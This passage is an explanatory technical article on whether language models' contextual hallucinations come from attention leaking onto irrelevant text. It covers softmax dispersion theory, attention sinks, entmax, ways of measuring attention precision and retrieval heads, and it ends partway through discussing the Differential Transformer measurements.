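# Do language models' factual errors come from attention leaking onto irrelevant context?

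## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word and choosing one of the likely ones. People often paste documents into a model and then ask questions about them. The model sometimes responds with statements that are false or that the documents do not support, which are usually called hallucinations. One explanation involves attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word of the text to another. According to this explanation, the model answers incorrectly because its attention spreads over material irrelevant to the question and too little reaches the words that contain the answer. The misplaced attention is called attention leakage or, in some papers, attention noise.

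*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an error. Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, received three Wikipedia passages and the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", about a spaceship in the Star Wars films. One passage described how Han Solo lost the ship to thieves and got it back, and another said that its ownership had changed several times. The last, directly before the question, said that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. The model answered "Han Solo". A map of the attention from the model's answer to each passage showed a disproportionate share on one of the first two passages, at the expense of the one with the correct answer. Cuconasu and colleagues thought this likely contributed to the error.

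Two variants of the prompt complicate that reading. When the card-game passage was the only document, so attention had no other document to leak onto, the output was again "Han Solo". When passages about the novelist Richard Yates and the version history of Android replaced the other two Star Wars passages, the output was "Lando Calrissian". The card-game passage also contains the wrong name a few words before the right one, so a map that averages over whole passages cannot separate attention to the two names.

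### How attention works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream: the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. If $X$ stands for the vectors entering a layer and $X'$ for those leaving it, a common layout is

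$$Y = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(X)) + X, \qquad X' = \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(Y)) + Y,$$

where Norm rescales the vectors to a standard size.

The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, counted 1,024 of them across the layers of Llama2-7B. Each head uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determine how much weight the earlier position gets. The value is the content that the head copies from it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey, give the standard formula:

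$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

For a single position with query $q$, this means that each visible token $j$ gets a score $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $k_j$ is the token's key and $d_k$ is the length of the key. The attention weight of the token is then

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. In a language model a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

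In this invented example, an attention head assigns weights to three earlier tokens, with $d_k = 4$ and the query $q = (2, 0, 1, 1)$.

| Token | Key | $q \cdot k$ | Score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lando | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Solo | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| card | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

A head's attention precision is the share of its attention on the answer span, the tokens that state the correct answer. If "Lando" is the answer span, the head's attention precision is 0.665. The word "card" still receives 9 percent, because $e^{s}$ is never zero, so every token in view receives some attention and reduces the share left for the others.

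The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the residual stream. In the notation of Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a head $h$ writes

$$o_h = \sum_p \alpha_p\, W_O W_V\, x_p,$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight on position $p$, $x_p$ is the residual vector there, $W_V$ produces the value and $W_O$ maps it back into the stream. After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position with a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If full attention to "Lando" or to "Solo" would add 3 to the logit of that same name, the head in the table adds about 2.0 to "Lando" and 0.7 to "Solo". Hundreds of other heads and all the feed-forward parts add their own contributions, so a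 poor allocation in one head need not change the answer.

### Attention sinks

Much of the attention in a trained transformer goes to a token with almost no content. Su and colleagues define an attention sink as a token that has both a very large attention weight and very little information. They report that the first token receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in Llama and other widely used models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues measured a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average and 83 percent in one layer.

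A widely discussed explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that finds no relevant key must still put the weight somewhere. During training, this surplus settles on a token where it has little effect. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) offers a reason why this is usually the first token. Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never brings anything new into its vector. In experiments for *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), an extra learnable score in each head's softmax absorbed much of the surplus in some heads, but in others the first token remained the dominant sink.

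Sinks complicate any measurement of leakage. If the table above included a sink with a score of 3, the sink would take 64 percent of the weight. The weight on "Lando" would fall from 0.665 to 0.237 and the weight on "Solo" from 0.245 to 0.087, but the ratio between them would stay the same. A reader who saw only the 0.237 might conclude that irrelevant text had drawn weight away from the answer, when the head was just less active. A low weight on the answer span is evidence of leakage onto documents only after accounting for the sink.

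### Contextual hallucination and closed-book error

Chuang and colleagues use the term contextual hallucination for cases in which the input contains the correct facts but the model still produces an inaccurate output. The Millennium Falcon answer is an example. They distinguish these cases from errors made without input context, where the model relies on its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its parameters during training. A wrong answer to a question with no supporting document is called a closed-book error.

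Only a contextual hallucination has an answer span, meaning tokens in the prompt that state the answer. Without the three passages, the Millennium Falcon prompt has no such tokens, so there is no attention to the answer to sum. Heads still attend to the words of the question, and may do so well or badly, but the error can't be that too little attention reached the answer. The attention-precision explanation therefore can't cover closed-book errors unless its claim changes substantially.

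The two conditions also produce very different numbers of errors. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Llama2-7B answered 11 percent of questions correctly with no document and 56 percent with only the gold document, the passage that contains the answer. But the remaining 44 percent were not all contextual hallucinations. The prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to output "NO-RES" if no document held the answer, and the software cut every output at 15 tokens. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the study in *The Powerless Noise* and found that many wrong outputs were refusals or truncated answers. With a chat template, room for 100 tokens and a prompt without the five-token limit or the "NO-RES" instruction, Llama2's accuracy on the gold document alone rose from 61 to 81 percent. Refusals and truncated answers therefore have to be excluded before counting the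 contextual errors that attention might explain.

### Three parts of the claim

The claim became prominent with *Differential Transformer*, a preprint of October 2024 that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) published at the ICLR machine-learning conference the following year. They open by claiming that a transformer "tends to overallocate attention to irrelevant context". Their evidence was a retrieval task in which only a small proportion of the attention went to an answer in the middle of a set of documents. They used the term attention noise for the excess attention to everything else, and wrote that this noise "ultimately drowns out the correct answer". They built a transformer that subtracts one attention map from another to cancel the noise, and it made fewer errors in summaries and question answering.

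They were more careful about hallucination than later summaries of the claim tend to be. They tested only cases in which the context held the correct facts, and they wrote that the improvement "possibly stems from" better focus on essential information. They cited *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) for the view that misallocated attention is a primary reason for contextual hallucination. *OPERA* fits the claim poorly, because it studied models that describe images and linked their errors to excessive focus on a few tokens, such as full stops, while the image received too little. Those models did give the evidence too little attention, but the attention was concentrated on the wrong tokens, which is nearly the opposite of spreading over irrelevant context.

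"Attention leakage causes hallucination" contains three separate assertions:

1. Attention spreads. When the context contains an answer span, a substantial share of the attention falls on irrelevant tokens.
2. The spread goes with errors. On comparable questions, attention precision is lower when the model answers wrongly than when it answers correctly.
3. Reducing the spread removes errors. If an experimenter moved attention back to the answer span and changed nothing else, some wrong answers would become right.

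The first claim can be true and the second false, for instance if most heads spread their weight in every case and a few others carry the answer. The second can be true without the third, because an obscurely worded question might scatter the attention and also cause an error in some other way. The original evidence in *Differential Transformer* bears directly on the first claim, but only indirectly on the third, because it compares two separately trained models. It leaves the second mostly open, because the paper measured attention on a number-retrieval task and hallucination on summarization and question answering.

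### Diffuse leakage and competition

Attention can miss the answer span in two ways. In diffuse leakage, many irrelevant tokens each take a small weight, and together they draw a large share away from the answer span. In competition, a few tokens that resemble or contradict the evidence each take a large weight. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) derives from the softmax formula that a thousand dissimilar tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, while a handful of near-copies of the evidence can halve the weight on it.

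How little the thousand tokens add depends on the gap in scores. Suppose the answer is one token and its score exceeds that of each of $n$ irrelevant tokens by $\Delta$. Its weight is then

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With a thousand irrelevant tokens in the context, the answer gets 0.96 of the attention when $\Delta = 10$ but only 0.13 when $\Delta = 5$. A single rival with the same score as the answer cuts the answer's weight to 0.5, even with no other tokens present. Both kinds of loss are therefore possible under the formula, and only measurement in real models can show which one occurs.

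If diffuse leakage causes the errors, accuracy should fall as irrelevant text accumulates, largely regardless of its subject, and a shorter context or a sharper softmax should help. If competition causes them, length should matter little, and one rival sentence may be enough to produce an error. Sharpening could even make these errors worse, because doubling every score widens the lead of whichever token is already ahead, even when that token is the rival.

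It is not always obvious which texts count as competitors. Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five classes. To illustrate them, they add texts to the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and record how each one changes the logit of "Berlin".

| Class | Content of the added text | Change in logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | names Berlin as Germany's capital | +4.8 |
| Related | names Paris as France's capital | +1.8 |
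| Random | the single word "Calculator" | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | a remark that computers are useful | −1.1 |
| Counterfactual | names Munich as Germany's capital | −2.6 |

The sentence about Munich is a clear case of competition. The sentence about Paris resembles the evidence just as closely, yet it raised the logit of the right answer, apparently because it demonstrates the task. Irrelevant text lowered that logit somewhat without competing at all, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the contradiction did. These figures come from one prompt, which the model can complete from its parameters, and a lower logit does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

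On real questions, the content of added passages affected accuracy even when their length was the same. Cuconasu and colleagues placed two extra 100-word passages before the gold document, and Llama2's accuracy fell from 56 to 40 percent when the passages were on the topic of the question and to 50 percent when they were random. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced both declines. Under their less restrictive prompt, 14 random passages lowered accuracy only from 81 to 79 percent, so diffuse leakage could account for only a small loss in a context of that size. They did not rerun the on-topic passages under that prompt, so it is unknown how much of the 16-point loss came from competition and how much from refusals and cut-off answers.

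## Theory: why softmax attention spreads as context grows

Each token added to a context reduces the attention on the answer. In a long context, most of the attention can stay on the answer only if the answer's lead in score over the irrelevant tokens can grow with the context.

### Attention precision for one head

With $g$ for the gap in scores (the $\Delta$ of the previous section), the precision of a one-token answer among $n$ irrelevant tokens is

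$$a = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}.$$

With a gap of 8, each irrelevant token has about 1/3,000 of the answer's weight. A thousand of them together have a third as much weight as the answer, and 32,000 have almost eleven times as much.

| Gap $g$ | Irrelevant tokens $n$ | Precision | Precision with one equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
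| 12 | 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The last column includes one rival token that scores as high as the answer, which adds 1 to the denominator. With a gap of 12, this rival takes more attention from the answer than 32,000 irrelevant tokens do. With a gap of 8 and 32,000 irrelevant tokens, the rival hardly matters because diffuse leakage has already taken nine tenths of the attention.

Precision is one half when $n e^{-g} = 1$, that is, when $g = \ln n$. The required gap is 6.9 for a thousand irrelevant tokens, 10.4 for 32,000 and 13.8 for a million. Each doubling of the context therefore calls for another 0.69. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derive the general condition for an answer of $k$ tokens that all have the top score. To keep a total share $c$ on them, the gap must be at least

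$$g \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{n}{k}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}\right).$$

The required gap is therefore 2.3 smaller for a ten-token answer than for a one-token answer, and 2.2 larger for a precision of 0.9 than for a precision of 0.5.

Real irrelevant tokens do not all have the same score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lets their scores vary at random and reaches the same conclusion, that a fixed gap eventually fails and constant attention needs a margin of order $\ln n$. The variation also takes weight from the answer, because a few high-scoring tokens get a large share. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, in a long context this is roughly equivalent to reducing the gap by $\sigma^2/2$. With $\sigma = 2$, an answer that scores 8 above the average irrelevant token gets a precision of about 0.29 among a thousand tokens, instead of the 0.75 it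 would get without variation.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) considers only the highest-scoring distractor. The maximum of $N$ normally distributed scores grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the answer's margin must grow at least that fast to keep any single distractor from winning. This is compatible with the faster $\ln N$ rate, which the margin needs to outweigh all the distractors together. $N$ here is the number of "effective" distractors, those with a real chance of scoring close to the answer, rather than the length of the context. A long document about something else may contain very few.

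### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax attention must eventually disperse, meaning that the weight on every individual token falls towards zero as tokens accumulate. Their basic result rests on two assumptions. All scores stay between fixed limits $m$ and $M$, however long the context is. The temperature $\theta$, a number that divides the scores before softmax exponentiates them, is also fixed and greater than zero. (The formulas above have $\theta = 1$.) Let $\delta = M - m$ be the spread of the scores. No token's numerator can exceed $e^{M/\theta}$, and the denominator is at least $n e^{m/\theta}$, where $n$ now counts all the tokens. The same reasoning in reverse gives a lower limit, so every weight satisfies

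$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

The gap $g$ can never exceed $\delta$. A fixed spread therefore rules out the logarithmic growth that constant precision requires.

The theorem extends this to whole transformers by showing why the scores are bounded. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite set. Feed-forward parts are continuous functions, which keep bounded inputs bounded, and attention only takes weighted averages. The queries and keys in every layer, and therefore the scores, stay within bounds that do not depend on input length. The conclusion applies to every global head, meaning any head that can attend to the whole context.

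Positional information can break this argument. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) treats bounded scores as an abstraction, not a fact about all trained transformers. An ordinary head's scores are bounded if its queries, keys and any positional bias are all limited in size. ALiBi, a common scheme, subtracts an amount proportional to distance from each score, so its positional bias has no limit as the context grows. A head that uses ALiBi can keep its attention sharp on recent tokens at any context length, but an answer far back in the context receives even less attention.

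Dispersion can also be measured by the entropy of the attention weights, $H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, which is 0 when one token has all the attention and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens have equal shares. *LM-Infinite* (2023) showed that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the entropy is at least $\ln n - 2B$. Vasylenko and colleagues later defined complete dispersion as $H/\ln n$ approaching 1, and proved that softmax with bounded scores and a fixed temperature always disperses completely as the context grows. $e^{H}$ can serve as an effective number of attended tokens. By the *LM-Infinite* bound, it is at least $n e^{-2B}$, so it must eventually grow in proportion to the context length.

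How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two open models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. The spread averaged 5.7 across heads in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give any one token at most about 7 percent of its attention. But the widest spread was 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. If those spreads stayed the same on longer inputs, the upper limit on a weight would not drop below 1 until the context reached 2.6 million tokens for the Gemma 2B head and more than 100 trillion for the Gemma 7B head. The theorem therefore puts almost no limit on the heads most able to pick out an answer in contexts of ordinary length.

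A model can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by breaking one of its assumptions. Multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to $\ln n$ makes the gap grow at the required rate, but doesn't help when a competing token has an equal score. Local attention limits the number of tokens each query can attend to. *Differential Transformer* subtracts one attention map from another, which is less certain to work because, as Veličković and colleagues point out, the subtraction happens after each map has gone through softmax, when both may already have dispersed.

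### Exact zeros with entmax

Softmax leaks because the exponential function never reaches zero. Entmax, a family of functions that can replace softmax, does reach it. For a parameter $\alpha > 1$ the weights are

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,s_i - \tau\big]_+^{\,1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. Every token with $(\alpha-1)s_i \le \tau$ gets exactly zero. Entmax turns into softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and larger values produce more zeros. The number of zeros depends on the scores. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, contrast this with top-$k$ selection, which keeps the same number of items for every query, however many are relevant.

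The three tokens from the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, show the difference. For $\alpha = 1.5$ the threshold is 0.089. The last two columns give the weights after adding a thousand more tokens, each scoring 0, to the context.

| Token | Softmax | Entmax | Softmax, longer context | Entmax, longer context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lando | 0.665 | 0.831 | 0.007 | 0.831 |
| Solo | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.003 | 0.169 |
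| card | 0.090 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

Under entmax, the added tokens fall below the threshold, so the attention weights don't change. Vasylenko and colleagues prove this for any case where the scores take only two values. If $k$ tokens share the higher score and the gap to the rest is at least $k^{-(\alpha-1)}/(\alpha-1)$, each of the $k$ tokens gets $1/k$ of the attention and the others get none, at any context length. For one answer token and $\alpha = 1.5$, a gap of 2 is enough. With the same gap and 32,000 irrelevant tokens, softmax would give the answer token 0.02 percent of the attention.

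Entmax can avoid dispersion, but it does not guarantee this by itself. If the number of tokens above the threshold grows in proportion to the context, attention spreads much as it does under softmax. Tokens also still compete for attention. If a second token had a score of 2, it and "Lando" would get 0.48 each. Entmax can also fail in a new way, because an answer that scores below the threshold gets no attention from that head. Vasylenko and colleagues note that the range of random scores widens with length, so a fixed $\alpha$ can discard relevant tokens in long contexts. To address this, they rescale the scores in each head according to length and content, and models they trained this way retrieved facts from long contexts better than softmax models did.

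### From spread to wrong answers

Dispersion provably causes mistakes in one setting. Veličković and colleagues consider a single head followed by a classifier that must name the highest-ranked item in a list of one high item and many copies of a lower one. Once the weight on the high item is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head's output is the same as for a list of only low items, so the classifier must get one of the two lists wrong. For a head with the average spread in Gemma 2B, the proof guarantees a mistake by about 38,000 items in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format, but only by about 2.5 billion with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

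They also trained such a head to name the class of the item with the largest value in a list. Training lists had up to 16 items, each with a random value between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. Accuracy was 98.6 percent for 16 items, 53.8 percent for 1,024 and 12.4 percent for 16,384, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Attention did disperse on longer lists, but the two largest values were also closer together, differing by 0.06 on average among 16 items and by only 0.001 among 1,024. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both diffuse leakage and competition.

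A language model has many heads and layers, and other routes by which the answer can reach the output. Ghaffari and colleagues do derive a limit on accuracy, but they assume that a model does no better than a baseline, such as guessing, once its attention to the evidence falls below some threshold. That assumption is the disputed part of the leakage explanation. Proving that attention spreads does not prove that answers will be wrong without an assumption of this kind, and whether it holds depends on how trained models behave.

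One of them is the size of $g$, which *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured in Llama-3.1-8B on the 1 to 2 percent of heads that attend most strongly to the passage containing the answer. The average token in that passage scored 7 to 10 above repeated filler about grass and sky, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the topic of the question. The paper's formula treats the answer passage as one token, which understates its share of attention. With 125 tokens in the passage, 128,000 tokens of other text, and gaps of 8.5 for filler and 2.5 for on-topic text, the precision formula gives about 0.83 when the other text is all filler, 0.10 when a tenth of it is on topic, and 0.01 when all of it is. These values are rough because they ignore variation among tokens within a passage, but they suggest that filler alone need not draw most of these heads' attention away from the answer,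 even in a very long context.

The gap may also change as the context grows. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) kept the supporting fact the same and increased the background text from nothing to 4,000 tokens. The fact received less attention and ranked lower among the tokens by weight. Dilution by low-scoring tokens alone would have left its rank unchanged, so some of the background tokens must have outscored it.

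Averages over heads can mislead. If most heads serve other purposes, they can disperse without harming the answer, provided that a few specialised ones stay sharp. Gemma's heads vary enough in spread to allow for this. By the theorem's upper limit, the head with the narrowest spread in the 2B model must disperse at a context length over 200,000 times shorter than the head with the widest.

Even when a head leaks attention, the harm depends on what the irrelevant tokens contribute. The head adds up value vectors weighted by attention, and small contributions in unrelated directions largely cancel. With $g = 8$, a thousand irrelevant tokens together hold a quarter of the attention. If their value vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions, their weighted sum has a length of about 0.008, compared with 0.75 for the answer. If they all point the same way, it is 0.25. Kukreja and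 colleagues varied the length of irrelevant text before a prompt from 1 to 300 tokens and found that the loss in the correct answer's logit levelled off at around 50. The attention that the responsible heads gave to the text also levelled off, so the result shows only that the harm did not keep growing with every added token, not that leaked attention is harmless.

Later layers may repair some of the damage. In ordinary language models, the residual stream keeps the vectors at different positions distinct, and later layers can amplify the differences again. This is why these models escape a result by Veličković and colleagues, who show that one fully dispersed layer makes all later layers disperse too in a transformer without residual connections, where every position attends to every other. Liu found signs that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model in which neutral filler did almost no harm,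 tolerates some dispersion. In the eight heads that attended most to the evidence, the share of attention on the evidence could fall to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short context, before the probability of the correct answer began to drop steeply. Liu did not intervene on the attention, so the threshold is a correlation from one synthetic retrieval task. Still, a fall in precision from 0.75 to 0.5, which looks severe in the formula, made almost no difference to that model's answers.

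## How attention to the answer span is measured

Liu's attention threshold of about 0.35 depends on how attention was measured. Liu measured it at the last token of the prompt, averaged it over eight selected heads, and included the attention sink in the total. Averaging over all heads would have given a lower value. Choices like these affect attention precision so much that two studies can report very different numbers for the same model even when their findings about what the model does are consistent.

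### The procedure

Measuring attention precision takes five steps:

1. Choose questions whose context contains the answer, and mark the tokens that state it. In a synthetic task the experimenter inserts the answer and so knows where it is. In a natural dataset, human annotators have marked the supporting text.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record every head's attention weights from one chosen position to all earlier tokens.
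3. Add up each head's weights on the answer span.
4. Divide each sum by the head's total attention to the tokens that count, which may be all tokens or only those in the documents.
5. Average over a chosen set of heads and layers, and then over questions.

For one question, the result is

$$P = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{\sum_{j\in S} a^{h}_{t,j}}{\sum_{j\in C} a^{h}_{t,j}},$$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads, $t$ is the position, $S$ is the answer span, $C$ is the set of tokens that count and $a^{h}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$. If $C$ contains every visible token, the denominator is 1.

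The first step, locating the marked answer in the model's tokens, can fail because annotators mark words or sentences, whose boundaries do not always match token boundaries. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, only 86 of 100 examples passed a check that the marked fact matched a definite set of tokens.

### The denominator

Suppose a head assigns 0.60 of its attention to the sink, 0.12 to the answer span, 0.08 to a distractor, and the remaining 0.20 to the question and the instructions.

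| Tokens that count | Total attention on them | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| All tokens except the sink | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Document tokens only | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The head seems to have missed the answer when precision is computed over all tokens (0.12), but to have found it when the sink is excluded (0.60). If the sink's weight changed and the other weights kept their proportions, only the first value would change, so precision over all tokens also reflects how active the head is.

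The measured precision also depends on whether dividing comes before or after combining the heads. Suppose one head puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink, 0.01 on the answer and 0.01 on everything else, while another puts none on the sink, 0.10 on the answer and 0.90 on everything else. Without the sink, their precisions are 0.50 and 0.10, which average 0.30. Summing the two heads' weights before dividing gives 0.11/1.02, or about 0.11. The 0.30 average comes mostly from the first head, which was hardly active.

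### The position

The last token of the prompt is the natural place to measure attention, because the model computes the first token of its answer there. At later positions, attention to the wrong passage may be a result of the error rather than its cause. For example, once a model has written "Han", some of its heads are likely to attend to earlier text containing "Han".

Some studies average over several positions instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored each head by its attention from all tokens of the question $q$ to all tokens of the gold documents $G$:

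$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in G} a^{h}_{t,j}.$$

Averaging attention over the question's tokens works only if the question comes after the documents, because a position cannot attend to later tokens. The average also includes positions where the question is still incomplete. At the word "who" in "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", the model has not yet processed the rest of the question. If the last token of a ten-token question gives 0.50 of its attention to the evidence and the other nine give 0.02 each, the average is 0.068. This does little harm when ranking documents or heads, as Zhang and colleagues did, but it makes the absolute number hard to compare with attention measured at one position.

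### Span length and repeated answers

A long span collects more attention than a short one even if the head's attention doesn't depend on content. If a head spread its attention evenly over 4,000 tokens, a one-token answer would get 0.025 percent, a 15-token sentence about 0.4 percent and a 125-token passage about 3 percent. Dividing by the number of tokens in the span corrects for this, but it lowers the score of a head that correctly attends to the one word that matters in a long sentence. Dividing by the share the span would get under even attention, which is its length divided by the context's length, has the same drawback, and the result also grows with the context's length even if the head's attention to the span stays constant.

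A head may also favour certain places in the prompt regardless of the question. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted the attention each document received in that run, leaving only the attention that depended on the question.

Rank-based measures avoid some of these problems, but they can disagree with one another. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* tracked the total attention on the supporting fact, the rank of its tokens by weight, and the share of its tokens that were among the 64 with the highest weights. All three worsened as the background text grew, even though any single background token became less likely to outrank a supporting token. This happened because the number of background tokens rose faster than their individual chances fell. For example, if 2 percent of 1,000 background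 tokens outrank the fact, 20 tokens are ahead of it, but if 1 percent of 4,000 do, 40 are. Anyone looking only at the pairwise comparison would have concluded that attention improved with length.

The context may also state the answer more than once. If two passages say that Lando Calrissian owned the ship and the annotator marked only one, attention to the other counts as leakage even though that passage also contains the right answer. A mention of his name in an unrelated cast list is harder to classify, because it isn't evidence for the answer, but a head that copies from it still promotes the correct name. Experimenters who build their own contexts can avoid the problem by inserting a fact that appears nowhere else. Those who use natural documents have to search for every mention and decide which to include in the answer span.

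### Retrieval heads

The choice of heads can change the result more than all the other choices together. If one head gives 0.80 to the answer and 31 others give 0.01 each, the average is

$$\frac{0.80 + 31\times 0.01}{32} \approx 0.035.$$

A layer in which all 32 heads put 0.035 of their attention on the answer span can have the same average as a layer in which one head attends strongly to the span and the rest barely do. Taking the maximum over heads would separate the two cases, but among a thousand heads, a few will attend strongly to almost any span, for example because they always attend to recent tokens. Many studies therefore select the relevant heads first and then measure only those.

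Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, gave a widely used method of selection. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the needle answers. A head copies a token if, while the model is writing that token, the head's largest weight falls on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, then

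$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, ten insertion depths and texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They classified a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

Across the tested models, which came from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent never copied a token. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long contexts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker retrieval heads responded only to some needles or to some of the words in them. Head scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned variants but below 0.1 between model families, so experimenters must identify the heads again for each family. *Full Attention Strikes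 Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two newer models, both 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. A small minority of their heads retrieved strongly, nearly all in the later half of the layers, while most relied on nearby text or sink tokens.

Attention to the answer span averaged over all heads therefore mostly reflects heads with other functions, and it can be very low even in a model that retrieves perfectly. Wu and colleagues also checked that the selected heads matter by disabling the 50 with the highest scores, about 5 percent of the total. Every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 percent. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered scores much less.

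Selecting heads by copying has limits. The threshold of 0.1 is a convention, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) leaves it as an adjustable setting. The score also counts only literal copying, so a head that finds the evidence for a paraphrased answer may score zero. Zhang and colleagues instead ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their QRscore on 70 realistic questions about long conversations. Only 8 of the top 32 heads by QRscore were also among the top 32 by copying. Disabling the 32 QRscore heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the 32 copying heads caused a much smaller decline, even though they had been identified using the needle test. *DySCO* (2026), a method for strengthening attention during generation, adopted the QRscore because the heads it selects worked well across many tasks.

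Both methods can bias a comparison between right and wrong answers. The copying score credits a head only while the model is writing the correct tokens, so it favors heads that were active in successful answers. If an experimenter then compares successes and failures on the same questions, some of the difference in precision will come from how the heads were selected. Selecting heads on separate questions removes this circularity. It does not help if different heads take over in a harder context, because the precision of the original heads then falls even though the model still reads the evidence.

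Findings on retrieval heads also show why attention to the sink should be measured separately. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. When a model copied an irrelevant sentence instead, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. Precision over all tokens is low in both cases, but it can differ between them when the sink is excluded. For example, a head that gives 0.96 of its attention to the sink, 0.02 to the answer and 0.02 to other text has a precision of 0.02 with the sink included and 0.50 with it excluded. This head barely retrieves anything, and irrelevant text is not drawing its attention away from the answer.

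### The measurements in *Differential Transformer*

The best-known numbers for attention leakage come from a version of the needle test. The prompts for *Differential Transformer* contained short sentences that each assigned a "magic number" to a city, and the model had to give the number for a named city. The answer sentence stood at one of five depths, from the beginning of the context (0 percent) to the end (100 percent), with the other sentences at random places. Two models of about three billion parameters took the test: an ordinary transformer and one with differential attention, which subtracts one softmax map from another. *Differential Transformer* reports these "normalized attention scores":

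| Depth of the answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, answer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Transformer, noise | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Differential, answer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Differential, noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

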